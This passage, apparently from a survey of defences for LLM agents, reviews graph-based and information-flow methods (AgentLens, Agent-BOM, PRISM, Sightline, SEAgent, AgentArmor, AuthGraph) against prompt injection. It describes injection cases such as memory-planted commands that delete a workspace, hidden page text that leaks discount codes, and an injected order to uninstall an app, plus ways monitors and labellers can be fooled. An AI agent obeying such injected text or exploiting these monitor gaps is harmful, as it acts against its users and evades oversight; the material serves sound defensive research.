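That comes to 14 paths per agent, few enough for a person to read. An audit took about 40 minutes on average. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities already have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The number of weaknesses did not predict the number of paths well. Goose had almost ten times as many weakness notes as Roo-Code but only one more path.

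The "confirmed" cases come from an auditor that supplies all the input over several turns, so someone who controls only one web page has less to work with. In some of the published cases, the harmful text is in the user's own request. In others, it is in a file in the code repository or in the response from an MCP server. A flaw in Aider shows how a guardrail can be on a path without blocking it. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but neither that step nor the fetching code checks whether the address belongs to an internal service that outsiders shouldn't reach, so a user who clicks "yes" lets the request through. In a graph like AgentSecGraph's, the confirmation step would be represented by a `may_guard` edge.

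Lv and colleagues also ran an older tool, AgentFuzz, on Aider. It found 171 call chains leading to 44 sensitive operations. After they removed the chains unrelated to normal use, AgentFuzz produced 30 test messages, none of which reached its target. AgentFuzz uses single prompts, so it is at a disadvantage against a method that takes several turns, and the comparison comes from a competitor. Still, the gap between 171 code paths and no confirmed attacks is large, particularly since AgentLens found eight vulnerabilities in the same program.

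### A graph of what the agent did

An audit before release examines what an agent could do, but after an incident the operator wants to know what it did and why. An ordinary log is a poor source for that because it may record that the agent deleted a file but not whether the instruction came from the user or from a retrieved document. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph for this purpose called Agent-BOM, short for "agent bill of materials", after the lists of components that software suppliers publish.

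The Agent-BOM graph has two layers of nodes, connected by four families of edges. The static layer contains what the agent has before it starts, including its prompts, models, tools, knowledge sources and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains the steps of a run: content from outside, the agent's goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and what it observed afterwards.

| Family | Examples | What an edge records |
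|---|---|---|
| Structural | `has_prompt`, `loads_tool` | What the agent consists of |
| Runtime | `flows_to`, `influences` | One step led to another |
| Cross-layer | `reads_from`, `invokes`, `writes_to` | A step used or changed something in the static layer |
| Cross-agent | `sends_to`, `delegates_to` | One agent passed content or a task to another |

Nodes and edges also have security attributes, such as the source of a piece of text, its trust level, whether a user confirmed an action, and what changed in the environment.

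Li and colleagues built these graphs with a plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files, memory, email and other agents. The plugin collects the static nodes from code and configuration and the runtime nodes from logs. It also records events where the logs alone would have too little detail, such as when OpenClaw assembles a prompt. Finally, it joins everything with edges and adds the attributes.

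An audit rule on this graph has four parts, written

*R* = ⟨*v*entry, *P*back, *P*fwd, *C*⟩.

The entry *v*entry is the node or edge where the audit starts because something there looks wrong. It is often close to the harm, unlike AgentLens's entry nodes, where outside text comes in. The backward trace *P*back follows edges upstream to the problem's source, and the forward trace *P*fwd follows them downstream to its effects. The conditions *C* are tests on the attributes and the shape of the path, and the audit reports a violation only if they hold. For example, under the rule for tool misuse, the audit starts at a tool call, traces back to the context behind the decision to make it, and traces forward to the observed result. It reports misuse if the parameters are dangerous, untrusted content influenced them, and the effects went beyond the original task.

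Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each risk on OWASP's agentic list, and tested them on four staged attacks that together covered all ten risks. In the first, an attacker gets the agent to save a destructive command to long-term memory by passing it off as a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieves and runs the command, which deletes its workspace. A log of the second session would show a deletion prompted by the agent's own memory. In Agent-BOM, both sessions connect to the same memory node, so the backward trace continues through it to the message that planted the command. The other three attacks involve a malicious skill disguised as a weather tool, a tampered message between cooperating agents, and an agent whose system prompt contains a false claim of authority.

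The audit reconstructed the attack in all four scenarios, which is evidence that the graph can represent such attacks but does not establish a detection rate. Li and colleagues took the attacks from earlier research and staged them themselves, so they knew what had happened in each run. They report no harmless runs on which the rules could have raised false alarms, and they state that Agent-BOM guarantees neither complete detection nor freedom from false positives. Some conditions also cannot be checked from the graph alone. The rule for goal hijacking requires that the agent's goal deviate in meaning from the original request, so whoever applies the rule needs a way to compare the meanings of the two texts.

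### An email rule for the shop

A rule in this form for the shop assistant could target emails that the supplier's page has brought about.

| Part | Shop rule |
|---|---|
| Entry | Any call to the email tool T |
| Backward trace | From the recipient and text of the email, through the mail agent B and the parsed instruction I, to the model call in which the front agent A produced I, and to everything in that call's context |
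| Forward trace | From the call to the mail server's response |
| Conditions | (1) The server accepted the email. (2) The recipient is not the address on the customer's account, or the text fits no approved template. (3) The context in which A produced I included text from the supplier's page W |

Suppose a customer asks for the delivery date by email. A reads the supplier's page, and B sends the date to the customer. The run contains the whole path W → A → I → B → T, so a bare reachability check would raise an alarm. The rule does not, because condition 2 fails. If hidden text on the page gets A to request an email to a stranger, all three conditions hold, and the report includes the path back to the page.

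The rule also misses some failures. If the supplier's page gives a false delivery date, the email carries that date to the right address in an approved template, and the rule reports nothing. The discount code could leak in the same way, unless the shop adds a second rule that traces backward to look for text from the system prompt. Condition 3 can cause false alarms. If a customer asks for a copy to be sent to a spouse while the supplier's page is in the context, the rule would report an innocent email. The graph records that A had read the page, but whether this should count as influence is a question about all model calls.

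Condition 3 also depends on what the plugin logs. If the plugin doesn't record what was in A's context, the trace stops at I, the condition can't hold, and the email to the stranger goes unreported. The shop would do better to treat an unknown origin as untrusted.

Condition 2 does most of the detection here, and ordinary code could check it before the email leaves. The graph adds a trace that explains what happened. An operator who sees an email to a strange address already knows that something went wrong, and the path also shows which page to remove and which other conversations to examine.

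### Missed paths and unconfirmed ones

Each of these searches misses different things. Toxic flow analysis misses whatever the labels leave out, including secrets that reach the model without going through a tool. Its graph can also go out of date, because a supplier can change a tool after the scan. Invariant Labs has a separate warning for changed tool descriptions, which helps if the user runs the scanner again. MCP-BiFlow covers what happens inside a server but not what the agent does with the result. AgentSecGraph can lose track of a value that passes through several functions. Agent-BOM records only the paths that a run took, so it can't reveal an attack that nobody has tried.

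The filtering in AgentLens is a further risk. It keeps one path for each combination of start, end and weaknesses, regardless of guardrails. Two routes could therefore fall into the same group even though only one has a working guardrail. If AgentLens keeps that one, the test fails and the other route is never tested.

AgentLens tested 70 paths, 26 of them without success, but those 26 are not necessarily false alarms. A guardrail may have blocked the attack, the program may never follow that path, the model may have declined on that occasion, or the test may not have been good enough. Lv and colleagues have some evidence that the last two matter. They kept the graph for Aider fixed and generated new tests five times. Each run confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities, with a mean of 7.2, so one run found eight and the other four found seven. Each of those four runs therefore failed to confirm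 at least one real vulnerability.

So the 62.86% is better read as a lower bound, at least for an attacker with as much control over the input as the auditor had. It can't be compared with MCP-BiFlow's 118 out of 549, because the two projects count paths differently and require different proof. In both cases, though, a path is a good reason to run a test but not enough to report a flaw. Treating every path as a vulnerability would have been wrong, or at least unsupported, in more than a third of cases with AgentLens and nearly four fifths with MCP-BiFlow.

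A search that finds no path is harder to use, because none of these tools is claimed to find every path. In tests against lists of known flaws, MCP-BiFlow missed two of 32, and AgentLens missed five of 20 in OpenClaw. Both lists contain only published flaws. There was no such list for the five coding agents, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish how many vulnerabilities remain in them.

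## What counts as a flow through a model call

In the shop assistant, every path from an input to an exit passes through the front agent A, and all of A's text comes from model calls. The supplier's page W can therefore affect an email only if its presence in the context affects what the model generates. An analyser must determine this for every input of every call, and it can't do so from the application's code alone.

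### No source code to read

When an analyser follows data into a function, it must determine which arguments affect the result. It can do this from the function's code or from a dataflow summary, a short record such as "the result depends on the first argument but not the second". Summaries of ordinary functions can be tested. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026), a language model writes the summaries for a taint tracker, and a separate check, applied to 2,535 methods, establishes whether they are sound. The model has to write the summaries only once, but the user has to repeat the check after every change to the program.

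A model call has no code to check a summary against. The application's source shows how it fills in the prompt and what it does with the reply, but the step in between happens in the model's weights. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (natural language/programming language), Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that established analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep treat the reply as opaque and never mark it as suspicious. They therefore miss every flow that goes through the model, and would find no path from the supplier's page to the shop's email tool.

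### The safe default and its cost

The safe default is to assume that every input reaches every output. In Denning's notation, the output's security class is the combination of the classes of everything in the context:

class(*o*) = class(*p*₁) ⊕ class(*p*₂) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*p*ₙ)

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), this is all anyone can currently assume, because passing labels through a language model more precisely remains an open problem. FIDES, an agent planner that attaches labels to its data, follows the same rule, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls "sound but may be overly conservative". The rule assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, and an attacker can't defeat it with clever wording because the wording doesn't affect the label.

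The drawback is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they cover nearly everything. The system prompt makes all of the shop assistant's text operator-only, even a greeting. If the assistant reads the supplier's page in its second turn and keeps its own replies in the context, everything it writes from then on also has low integrity.

Some of those labels are wrong. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts from 2,103 families of open-source repositories (a family is a repository with its forks). Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them, or refused the request. So for a single call, the default is right about more than six inputs in seven. But an agent makes many calls, and each false label carries over into the next call.

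### PRISM's five levels and 25 labels

PRISM, the method in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, tries to find the inputs that don't reach the output by comparing the two from outside. It represents a model call as

*o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ])

where *T* is the prompt template, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the values that the program inserts into it, *M* is the model and *o* is the output. Each slot in the template is a placeholder. For each placeholder, PRISM asks how much of its content shows up in *o* and sorts the answer into one of five levels. The examples here come from the shop.

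| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The exact words | "Ships on 14 May" appears in the reply |
| L3 | The meaning, in other words | "Your order leaves us on the 14th of May" |
| L2 | The main points | Two sentences summarise a page of return rules |
| L1 | A signal, such as a score or a yes | A long complaint becomes "urgency: 4" |
| L0 | Nothing visible | A rule about politeness leaves no trace |

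PRISM also considers the form of the output, which may be prose, structured data or something a computer can execute. The form matters in one of the study's vulnerabilities, in the OpenClaw agent, where the attacker's message contains a shell command that prints the password file. The agent runs the command if the model puts it into a tool call, but not if the model only mentions it in a sentence.

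Two of the researchers drew up 15 labels from these two dimensions and added ten more after reading 200 sampled pairs of placeholder and output. A placeholder can have several labels.

| Group | Level | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | L4 | Fragment Copy, Template Slotting, Keyword Echo |
| Rewrite | L3 | Paraphrase Rewrite, Persona Rewriting, Translation, Standalone Question Rewrite |
| Compression | L2 | General Summarization, Evidence-Constrained Summary |
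| Format | L1–L4 | JSON-Only Template, Non-JSON Template, Behavioral Constraint |
| Decision | L1 | Binary Decision, Computed Number, Category Label, Ranking |
| Generation | L1–L4 | Content Expansion, Code Snippet, CLI Commands |
| Gating | L0 | Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal |
| Weak or none | L0 | Mostly Common Knowledge, Ignored, Unclassifiable |

Four of the labels mean that the content does not reach the output:

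*N* = {Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities, Policy Refusal}

Let *L*(*p*) be the set of labels that placeholder *p* received. Then

reach(*p*) ⇔ *L*(*p*) ⊄ *N*

A placeholder reaches the output unless all its labels are in *N*. Doubtful cases count as reaching it, so *N* excludes "Unclassifiable". *N* also excludes "Mostly Common Knowledge", because an input that only picks the topic still has some influence.

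The output is therefore tainted if and only if at least one tainted placeholder reaches it. If every placeholder reached the output, this rule would be the same as the safe default, which treats the output as tainted whenever any placeholder is.

### One call in the shop

Suppose a customer writes, "Please email me the delivery date for my kettle." The front agent's context has four placeholders, and its output is "Send the delivery-date template to this customer, date 14 May." Plausible labels would be these:

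| Placeholder | Value in this call | Label | Reaches *o*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Refund rules and the discount code | Ignored | No |
| U | The customer's request | Content Expansion | Yes |
| K | The kettle's capacity and colours | Ignored | No |
| W | A page with "ships on 14 May" | Template Slotting | Yes |

W has low integrity and reaches the output, so the instruction has low integrity too, and the shop should check it before sending anything. P is operator-only but doesn't reach the output, so the email may go to the customer. PRISM's answer is better for this call because the safe default would have made the instruction operator-only as well and blocked the email unnecessarily.

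Now suppose the supplier's page also contains a hidden instruction to include any discount codes the assistant knows. If the model complies, P's label changes from Ignored to Fragment Copy, and the code is sent out by email. The system prompt and the template are unchanged, and only W is different. Whether one placeholder's content reaches the output can therefore depend on the content of another.

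### How PRISM performed

To test PRISM, Xu and colleagues started from PromptSet, a collection of Python applications from GitHub that call language models. They didn't have the applications' real inputs, so a program inferred a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code, filled in the prompt and ran it. This produced 8,119 pairs of placeholder and output. Three models from different companies labelled every pair, then saw one another's labels and reasons for up to three rounds. The researchers kept a label if at least two of the models endorsed it. For 7.0% of the pairs, all the labels they kept were in *N*.

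The security test used 353 pairs from 62 files. Each pair consisted of a placeholder and a dangerous sink, such as a function that runs code or queries a database. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could get content through the model to that sink. The majority answered yes for 110 pairs and no for 243.

For each pair, PRISM predicts "no" if all of the placeholder's labels are in *N*. Otherwise, a language model reads the program's code and judges whether the output can reach the sink. In the results below, precision is the share of "yes" predictions that were right, recall is the share of real flows that the method found, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

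| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "yes" for every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| A language model judges everything at once, without labels (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The paper's error analysis doesn't match these figures. It lists 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, but a recall of 93.6% on 110 real flows means about 7 missed flows, and a precision of 72.5% then means about 39 false alarms. The counts don't match the other three versions of PRISM either, because 17 errors of each kind would make precision, recall and F1 all 84.5%, and no version achieved an F1 that high. The revised paper has the same discrepancy.

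PRISM has about 204 fewer false alarms than predicting "yes" every time, but the labels can account for at most 38 of these. The label "Ignored" applied to only 30 of the 353 pairs. The other three labels in *N* are missing from the published breakdown, which omits any label with fewer than five pairs, so they add at most 12 pairs, for a total of 42. At most 38 of those were real negatives, so the step that reads the code must have removed at least 166 of the 204 false alarms. The study did not test the same code-reading step with the safe default kept at the model call, which would have been a natural comparison.

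The gain was also small in a second application, where Xu and colleagues used the labels to shorten backward slices. The average reduction over 295 files was 1.1%. The 23% figure they emphasise comes from the 14 files where there was anything to cut.

They also tested PRISM on real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. They checked every closed prompt injection report in its repository and could still reproduce six, since newer model training had stopped the others. For each of the six, they compared the code before and after the patch. PRISM got all 12 cases right. Before the patches, the attacker's text was always labeled Content Expansion. Afterwards, it was labeled Ignored in five cases and Policy Refusal in one. This is a good result on a tiny sample, but the labels after patching show only that the model didn't act on one particular attack, and it may still act on the same attack worded differently.

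### Soundness that depends on the labels

Xu and colleagues describe PRISM as "sound relative to its labeling", meaning that it never misses a real flow if no placeholder that really reaches the output gets only labels from *N*. This is true by definition, because PRISM misses a flow exactly when a placeholder that reaches the output gets only labels from *N*. The claim would therefore hold even if the labels were assigned at random.

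The labels' error rate therefore matters most, but most of the paper's evidence doesn't measure it. The three models agreed well beyond chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the value was 0.72 when two human labellers joined them on 200 pairs, but labellers can agree and all be wrong. The estimated chance that the next file needs a new label is 0.09%, which suggests that the list of labels is nearly complete but not that each placeholder gets the right one. The majority rule can also discard a flow when only one of the three labellers sees a trace of the input in the output. A more cautious rule would keep the flow if any labeller saw a trace.

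The most direct evidence comes from the security test, where the reviewers judged that four of the 30 pairs labelled Ignored could carry an attacker's content to the sink. That share is far from zero, though it isn't quite PRISM's error rate, because the sample is small and a pair labelled Ignored may have a second label that marks it as reaching. The researchers themselves mention a system prompt that was labelled Ignored but shaped the style of the output.

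The four cases may also have arisen because the labels were based on a plausible value for each placeholder, while the reviewers considered any value an attacker might choose. A model that ignores an ordinary CV footer might well follow instructions placed in one. Labelling each call as it happens, with its actual inputs, would avoid this mismatch, though an attacker could then try to hide their text's influence from the labellers.

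Even a correct label doesn't establish noninterference, because it describes only a single run. Suppose the model refuses to summarise a hidden document because the document contains something forbidden. The run is labelled Policy Refusal, which counts as nothing reaching the output. But the model would have summarised a harmless document, so anyone who sees the refusal learns something about the hidden one through an implicit flow.

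### Looking inside the model

Sightline, a later tool from some of the same researchers, replaces the labellers with measurements of the model's attention. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text at each position. Many units called heads each spread their weight over that earlier text. Sightline records how much weight each head gives to each placeholder while the model produces the output, and a small classifier, trained on labelled calls, predicts which inputs the model used in the output.

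It would be convenient if an input with almost no attention could safely count as unused. Xu and colleagues prove that it can't. Take a head that divides its weight between a placeholder with value *u* and a fixed position elsewhere, giving the placeholder the share

*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−20*u*))

When *u* is −1, the share is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. When *u* is +1, the share is almost 1 and the output changes. So the placeholder decides the output, even though a measurement taken at *u* = −1 would find almost no attention to it. This may be rare in practice, since none of the 11,746 real flows measured in one model had such faint attention, but an attacker would look for the rare cases.

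Measuring sensitivity has a similar weakness. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much information the output carries about an input from how much small changes to that input would shift the model's probabilities. If the model is nearly certain of a yes-or-no answer, small changes barely shift the probabilities, although a larger change to the input could reverse the answer.

Sightline therefore offers a statistical guarantee. Users choose an acceptable miss rate, and Sightline sets its threshold using calls whose flows are already known. With a 1% target, it missed about 1% of the real flows in new repositories and removed between 44% and 66% of the false ones, depending on the model. The guarantee assumes that new calls resemble the ones used for calibration. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary use, but an attacker who designs an input to be missed breaks it.

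Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on an agent under attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Sightline removed half of the false labels, and a policy that blocked risky tool calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. With only 34 calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%, and the attacks were not designed to fool Sightline.

### Regenerating the answer

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, also estimate which inputs mattered, but their guarantee doesn't depend on the estimate. Their system works in four steps:

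1. Run the model on the full context and obtain an answer *y*.
2. Search for less restrictive labels under which *y* would still be almost as likely. For each candidate label, keep only the documents that the label permits and calculate how likely *y* is with those alone.
3. Choose one of the labels that pass, and run the model again with only the permitted documents in the context, to obtain a new answer *y*′.
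4. Discard *y* and return *y*′ with the chosen label.

The search measures likelihood by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of *y*. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8 with the full context and 0.75 without the untrusted documents, removing them raises the perplexity from 1.25 to about 1.33. In one experiment the permitted rise was 0.2, so the system would drop the documents. If the probability fell to 0.1 without them, the perplexity would be 10 and the system would keep them.

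One of their examples is a question about the population of New York City. A web search returns a trusted page with the figure 8.4 million and an untrusted page with "around 8 million". The trusted page is enough, so the system regenerates the answer from that page alone and labels it trusted.

With the regeneration step, we can rule out a document's influence by checking the code around the model instead of the model itself. Showing that a document did not influence *y* requires knowing what the model would have written without it. For the wording of *y*′, it is enough to know that the code left the document out of the context. In the graph, this is an ordinary missing path, since no edge leads from the document to the second model call. The argument holds for any model and any injected text, provided that the documents are labeled correctly and nothing from the excluded ones has already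 entered the prompt.

Because the system regenerates the answer without the excluded documents, a mistake in the search can make the answer worse but can't let those documents influence its wording. In a test with pairs of news articles, when the smaller of two Llama-2 models chose a less restrictive label, it dropped a label that the answer needed about 23% of the time. If the system had only relabelled the original answer, those would have been false claims of "no flow". The loss of quality from regeneration can be considerable. In a separate test with 40 agent conversations, regenerating without a document that the answer needed lowered the answer's overlap with the reference answer by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

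The method helps only if the permitted documents are enough. In the news test, this was true of 647 out of 3,465 questions, and the smaller model found a better label for about 57% of those. In the agent test, it was true of 20 conversations by design, and the two models improved 17 and 19 of them. The shop's delivery dates are only on the supplier's page, so no regenerated answer could contain the date without being influenced by that page. The shop would still need a deliberate exception for that value.

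### What the choice of context reveals

The new answer doesn't depend on the excluded documents, but the decision to exclude them does, because the system makes it after running the model on everything, including the secrets. Siddiqui and colleagues don't treat this as a leak, but it can be one if an outsider can see which label the system chose or whether an answer arrived.

Suppose the shop's context includes a confidential memo about brands it plans to drop, and the system sends customers only answers with a public label. A customer asks whether the shop will still stock a certain brand next year. If the memo doesn't mention the brand, the full answer doesn't depend on the memo, so the system regenerates the answer from public documents and sends it. If the memo does mention the brand, the answer changes when the memo is removed, so the label stays confidential and the customer gets nothing.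 The customer can infer from the missing answer that the memo mentions the brand, then ask about other brands, learning up to one bit each time. By Goguen and Meseguer's definition, the memo interferes with what the customer sees, even though no sentence from it leaves the system.

The effect on integrity is milder. Someone who controls an untrusted page can't change the words of an answer that the system regenerates without that page, but they can add material that makes the page seem necessary, which prevents the system from labelling the answer as trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this as a way to degrade the service.

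Leaks through a program's choices are a familiar problem in information-flow research, and agents may make them worse. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for agent programs with labelled data, warns that where data and control are interchangeable, "leaks through control can be made efficient". One remedy is to treat the choice as data and give it the combined label of everything that influenced it. But the choice depends on the full context, so it would get the most restrictive label, and the search would no longer have any benefit.

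Siddiqui and colleagues point out a simpler remedy for an application that knows in advance who will receive the output. Such an application can skip the search and retrieve only the documents the recipient may see. The choice of documents no longer depends on the secrets, so it can't reveal them. This resembles secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data permitted at that level. In the shop, every model call that writes to a customer would get a system prompt without the discount code, whatever the customer asks.

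## Graphs built while the agent runs

Agent-BOM uses its audit graph to explain an incident after the agent has finished. A program can also build this kind of graph while the agent runs and search it before each proposed tool call takes effect. The simplest such program is a runtime monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or denies each call. Some designs use a language model for part of this work.

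Code can record some of the graph's edges, but a model has to infer others. The agent's framework calls each tool with the agent's arguments, receives the text it returns, and puts that text into a context, so its code can record each step as it happens. Nothing on a web page can rewrite those edges. The inferred edges describe causes, such as whether the recipient of an email came from the customer's request or from the supplier's page. The log doesn't contain that information, so the model has to read the page to infer it.

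### Rules on recorded paths

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe SEAgent, which relies on recorded edges. Its graph has nodes for users, agents, tools and the databases from which agents retrieve text. Each interaction adds to it:

- A user's request adds an edge from the user to the first agent.
- A tool call adds a new node for that call, with its arguments, and an edge from the agent.
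- A tool's result adds an edge from the tool back to the agent.
- Retrieved text adds an edge from the database to the agent.
- A message between agents adds an edge from the sender to the recipient.

SEAgent then applies mandatory access control, in which system-wide rules bind every program regardless of what the program wants. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or untrusted. A rule combines a path pattern with conditions on the labels. The main rule against injected instructions is, in simplified form:

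deny: tool *A* → \* → tool *B*

if *A* is external and its output is unfiltered, and *B* writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

The star is a wildcard for whatever is in between. SEAgent checks the most specific rules first, applies the first one that matches, and allows the call if none does. A rule can also make the system ask the user, who may then allow the pattern permanently, so the control is not always strictly mandatory.

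In the paper's main example, a user asks a text-message agent to read a new message. The graph then has two nodes, the user and the agent. The message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall the Slack app. The text-message agent passes this instruction on, which adds a third node and a second edge. The settings agent then calls `Uninstall_App` with the argument "Slack". SEAgent adds that call to the graph and blocks it, so the tool never runs and no edge leads back from it.

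This account leaves out the tool that read the message, which the rule above needs as its starting point. With that tool included, the path is message reader → text-message agent → settings agent → `Uninstall_App`. The rule matches this path only if someone has labelled the message reader as external, but a phone's own message store might be labelled local. The wildcard also has to cover two agents. The published pseudocode compares a pattern only with paths of the same length, so, taken literally, the rule matches a path with one agent in the middle and misses this one. Ji and colleagues clearly intend the wildcard to cover indirect routes, and an ordinary reachability search would find them.

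SEAgent in effect extends the safe default for model calls to whole agents, treating everything an agent does after reading something as influenced by it. This again leads to overblocking. SEAgent's labelling instructions give sending email as an example of moderate sensitivity, so after the shop's front agent has fetched the supplier's page, the rule would deny the delivery-date email as well as the malicious one. The graph also ignores timing. If one agent messages another and only afterwards reads a web page, the graph contains a path from the page to the second agent, even though the second agent received nothing from the page.

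### A new graph for each request

A round starts with a user's request and ends when the agents stop making calls. SEAgent then clears both the graph and the agents' contexts. If it kept both, a web search in one request would make a later, harmless request for a photo look suspicious. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction in a search result would stay in the agent's context after its edge had disappeared, and could lead the agent to grant location access on the next request.

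Users still refer back to earlier requests, so SEAgent stores past queries and tool results with their origins. At the start of a round, a language model picks the stored entries that seem relevant. Code copies them unchanged into the context and redraws an edge from each origin. The model returns only index numbers, so it cannot reword an entry or remove its origin. But it reads the entries, so a malicious one could affect which others it picks, and the graph has no edge for that influence. Resetting the graph also does not address flows across sessions through outside storage, such as a file that one round writes and another reads.

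### SEAgent's test results

AgentDojo, the benchmark that all three defences in this section use, has 97 user tasks and 629 injection scenarios in banking, travel, office work and Slack. Attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded with SEAgent. On an extended version of a second benchmark, InjecAgent, 7% to 80% of attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded, depending on the category, and SEAgent again stopped them all. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks between agents and used a case study, in which a downloaded search agent tells a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door.

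The benchmark attacks were not tailored to SEAgent's rules. Rewording them would help little against recorded edges, so an adaptive attacker would look for a wrong label or a flow that no rule covers. Wrong labels are a realistic risk. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the labels and people corrected them, and the model and the human labellers agreed least on sensitivity (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77). For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the human labellers rated it moderate. With the lower rating, the main rule would never have blocked that tool.

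Ji and colleagues measured task completion on other benchmarks, so they don't report how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks would be blocked by the rules that gave the 0% result. On API-Bank, a set of tool-using tasks, SEAgent raised only two false alarms when each task fitted into one request, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so that label would allow the information flow that the rule is meant to block.

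With the memory store switched on, average correctness on API-Bank fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, a drop the paper calls modest. On tasks with two tools, it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Token use rose by about a third, and single-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83. Searching the graph accounted for very little of the added time, since policy checks took three to six milliseconds in a separate test with several agents. That test ran without labels or active rules, so its good completion rates don't measure overblocking.

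### Asking a model what caused each call

In *AGENTARMOR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid overblocking by identifying the text that caused each call. Their system builds three graphs from the trace of a run. The control-flow graph puts the prompts, model calls, thoughts, tool calls and tool results in order. The data-flow graph shows how data moves. It leaves out the model calls and thoughts and adds data that tools touch, such as files. The program dependence graph combines the data edges with edges that show what led to each choice of tool.

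Their edges differ in how much an attacker can affect them:

| Edge | Example | Where AgentArmor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The user's prompt comes before the first model call | Trace |
| Input and output of a tool | A search term goes in and emails come out | Trace |
| Hidden effect of a tool | Copying a code repository creates a local folder | Registry of tool descriptions |
| Control dependency | An email led the agent to choose the payment tool | Language model |
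| Data dependency | The email supplied the amount | Language model |

The registry entries fill a gap in SEAgent's graph, where writing a file and reading it back are two unconnected calls. People can write these entries, or AgentArmor can generate them from the tools' descriptions.

For the last two rows, a language model reads the earlier prompts, the tool results and the agent's stated reasoning, and lists what contributed to each new call. Suppose a user asks for emails from Alex, one of them contains an instruction to pay Alex $10, and the agent calls the payment tool. The analysing model should attribute the choice of tool, the recipient and the amount to the email. AgentArmor then gives these nodes the email's low integrity, following the usual label rules. A type checker finds that they break the payment tool's policy, so AgentArmor stops the run.

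If the analysing model attributes the payment to the user instead, the same nodes get high integrity and the payment can pass. The recipient is ambiguous even in this simple case, because "Alex" appears in both the user's request and the email. An attacker could add text to the email that makes the payment look like part of the original request, and the type checker would then apply its rules correctly to an incorrect graph.

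Wang and colleagues report that AgentArmor cut attack success on AgentDojo from 41% to 3%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 72%. The figures vary somewhat within the paper. Across nine styles of attack, success fell from 28% to 4% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 3% with GPT-4o-mini. A comparison of five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) gives 5.2% for GPT-4o. AgentArmor took 20.89 seconds per run. Building the graph took about 70% of that time and used 13,609 tokens, while the type system took 1.13 seconds.

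None of the nine attack styles was designed to mislead the analysing model, yet the paper's related-work section describes AgentArmor as insensitive to adaptive attacks. A table in the appendix contradicts this, marking AgentArmor's method of inferring dependencies, a language model acting as judge, as not defending against adaptive attacks. According to the limitations section, mistakes in the model's reasoning also leave room for attackers. The appendix is more plausible because the judge has to read the attacker's text.

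### Comparing the run with a clean plan

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) start from this exposure in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*. They argue that injected text can make AgentArmor's graph builder attribute a decision to the wrong source, and they don't think any builder that reads the text can be immune. Their defence, AuthGraph, compares a graph that may be misleading with a second graph whose builder has never seen the injected text.

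The first, called the injected reasoning graph, comes from the full run. It has four types of node:

- *Input* is an instruction from the user.
- *Observation* is what a tool returned.
- *Decision* is the agent's choice of a tool or a parameter value.
- *Intermediate* is something the agent worked out along the way.

It also has three types of edge. EXTRACT means taking a piece of information from an observation, DERIVE covers reasoning and transformation, and INVOKE means running a tool. An INVOKE edge joins the chosen tool *d*tool and its *k* parameter values to the result *o*:

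{*d*tool, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ} → *o*

The checker ignores DERIVE and EXTRACT because they are the builder's interpretation of where information came from. It uses INVOKE only to obtain an ordered list of tool calls.

The framework's log already has such a list. In the published prompts, however, the builder, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) that reads the attack, draws all three types of edge. Any call it omits might never reach the checker. Taking the list straight from the log would make INVOKE a recorded edge and remove this weakness.

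The second graph, the authorisation graph, is a plan that a separate model writes from the user's request and the list of tools, with no access to anything the agent has read. It lists the expected calls and, for each parameter that matters to security, where its value may come from.

Take a user who wants a flight and a hotel for a conference. A tampered hotel listing tells the agent to book flight EVIL-123 and to open a certain web page. The plan requires the flight number to come from `search_flights`, which returned FL-456 and FL-789. AuthGraph has three checks:

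1. Once the plan is finished, code blocks any further call to a tool outside the authorised set.
2. If a call departs from the plan before that, a language model decides whether it is a harmless extra, a skipped step or suspicious. Here it flags the call that opens the web page.
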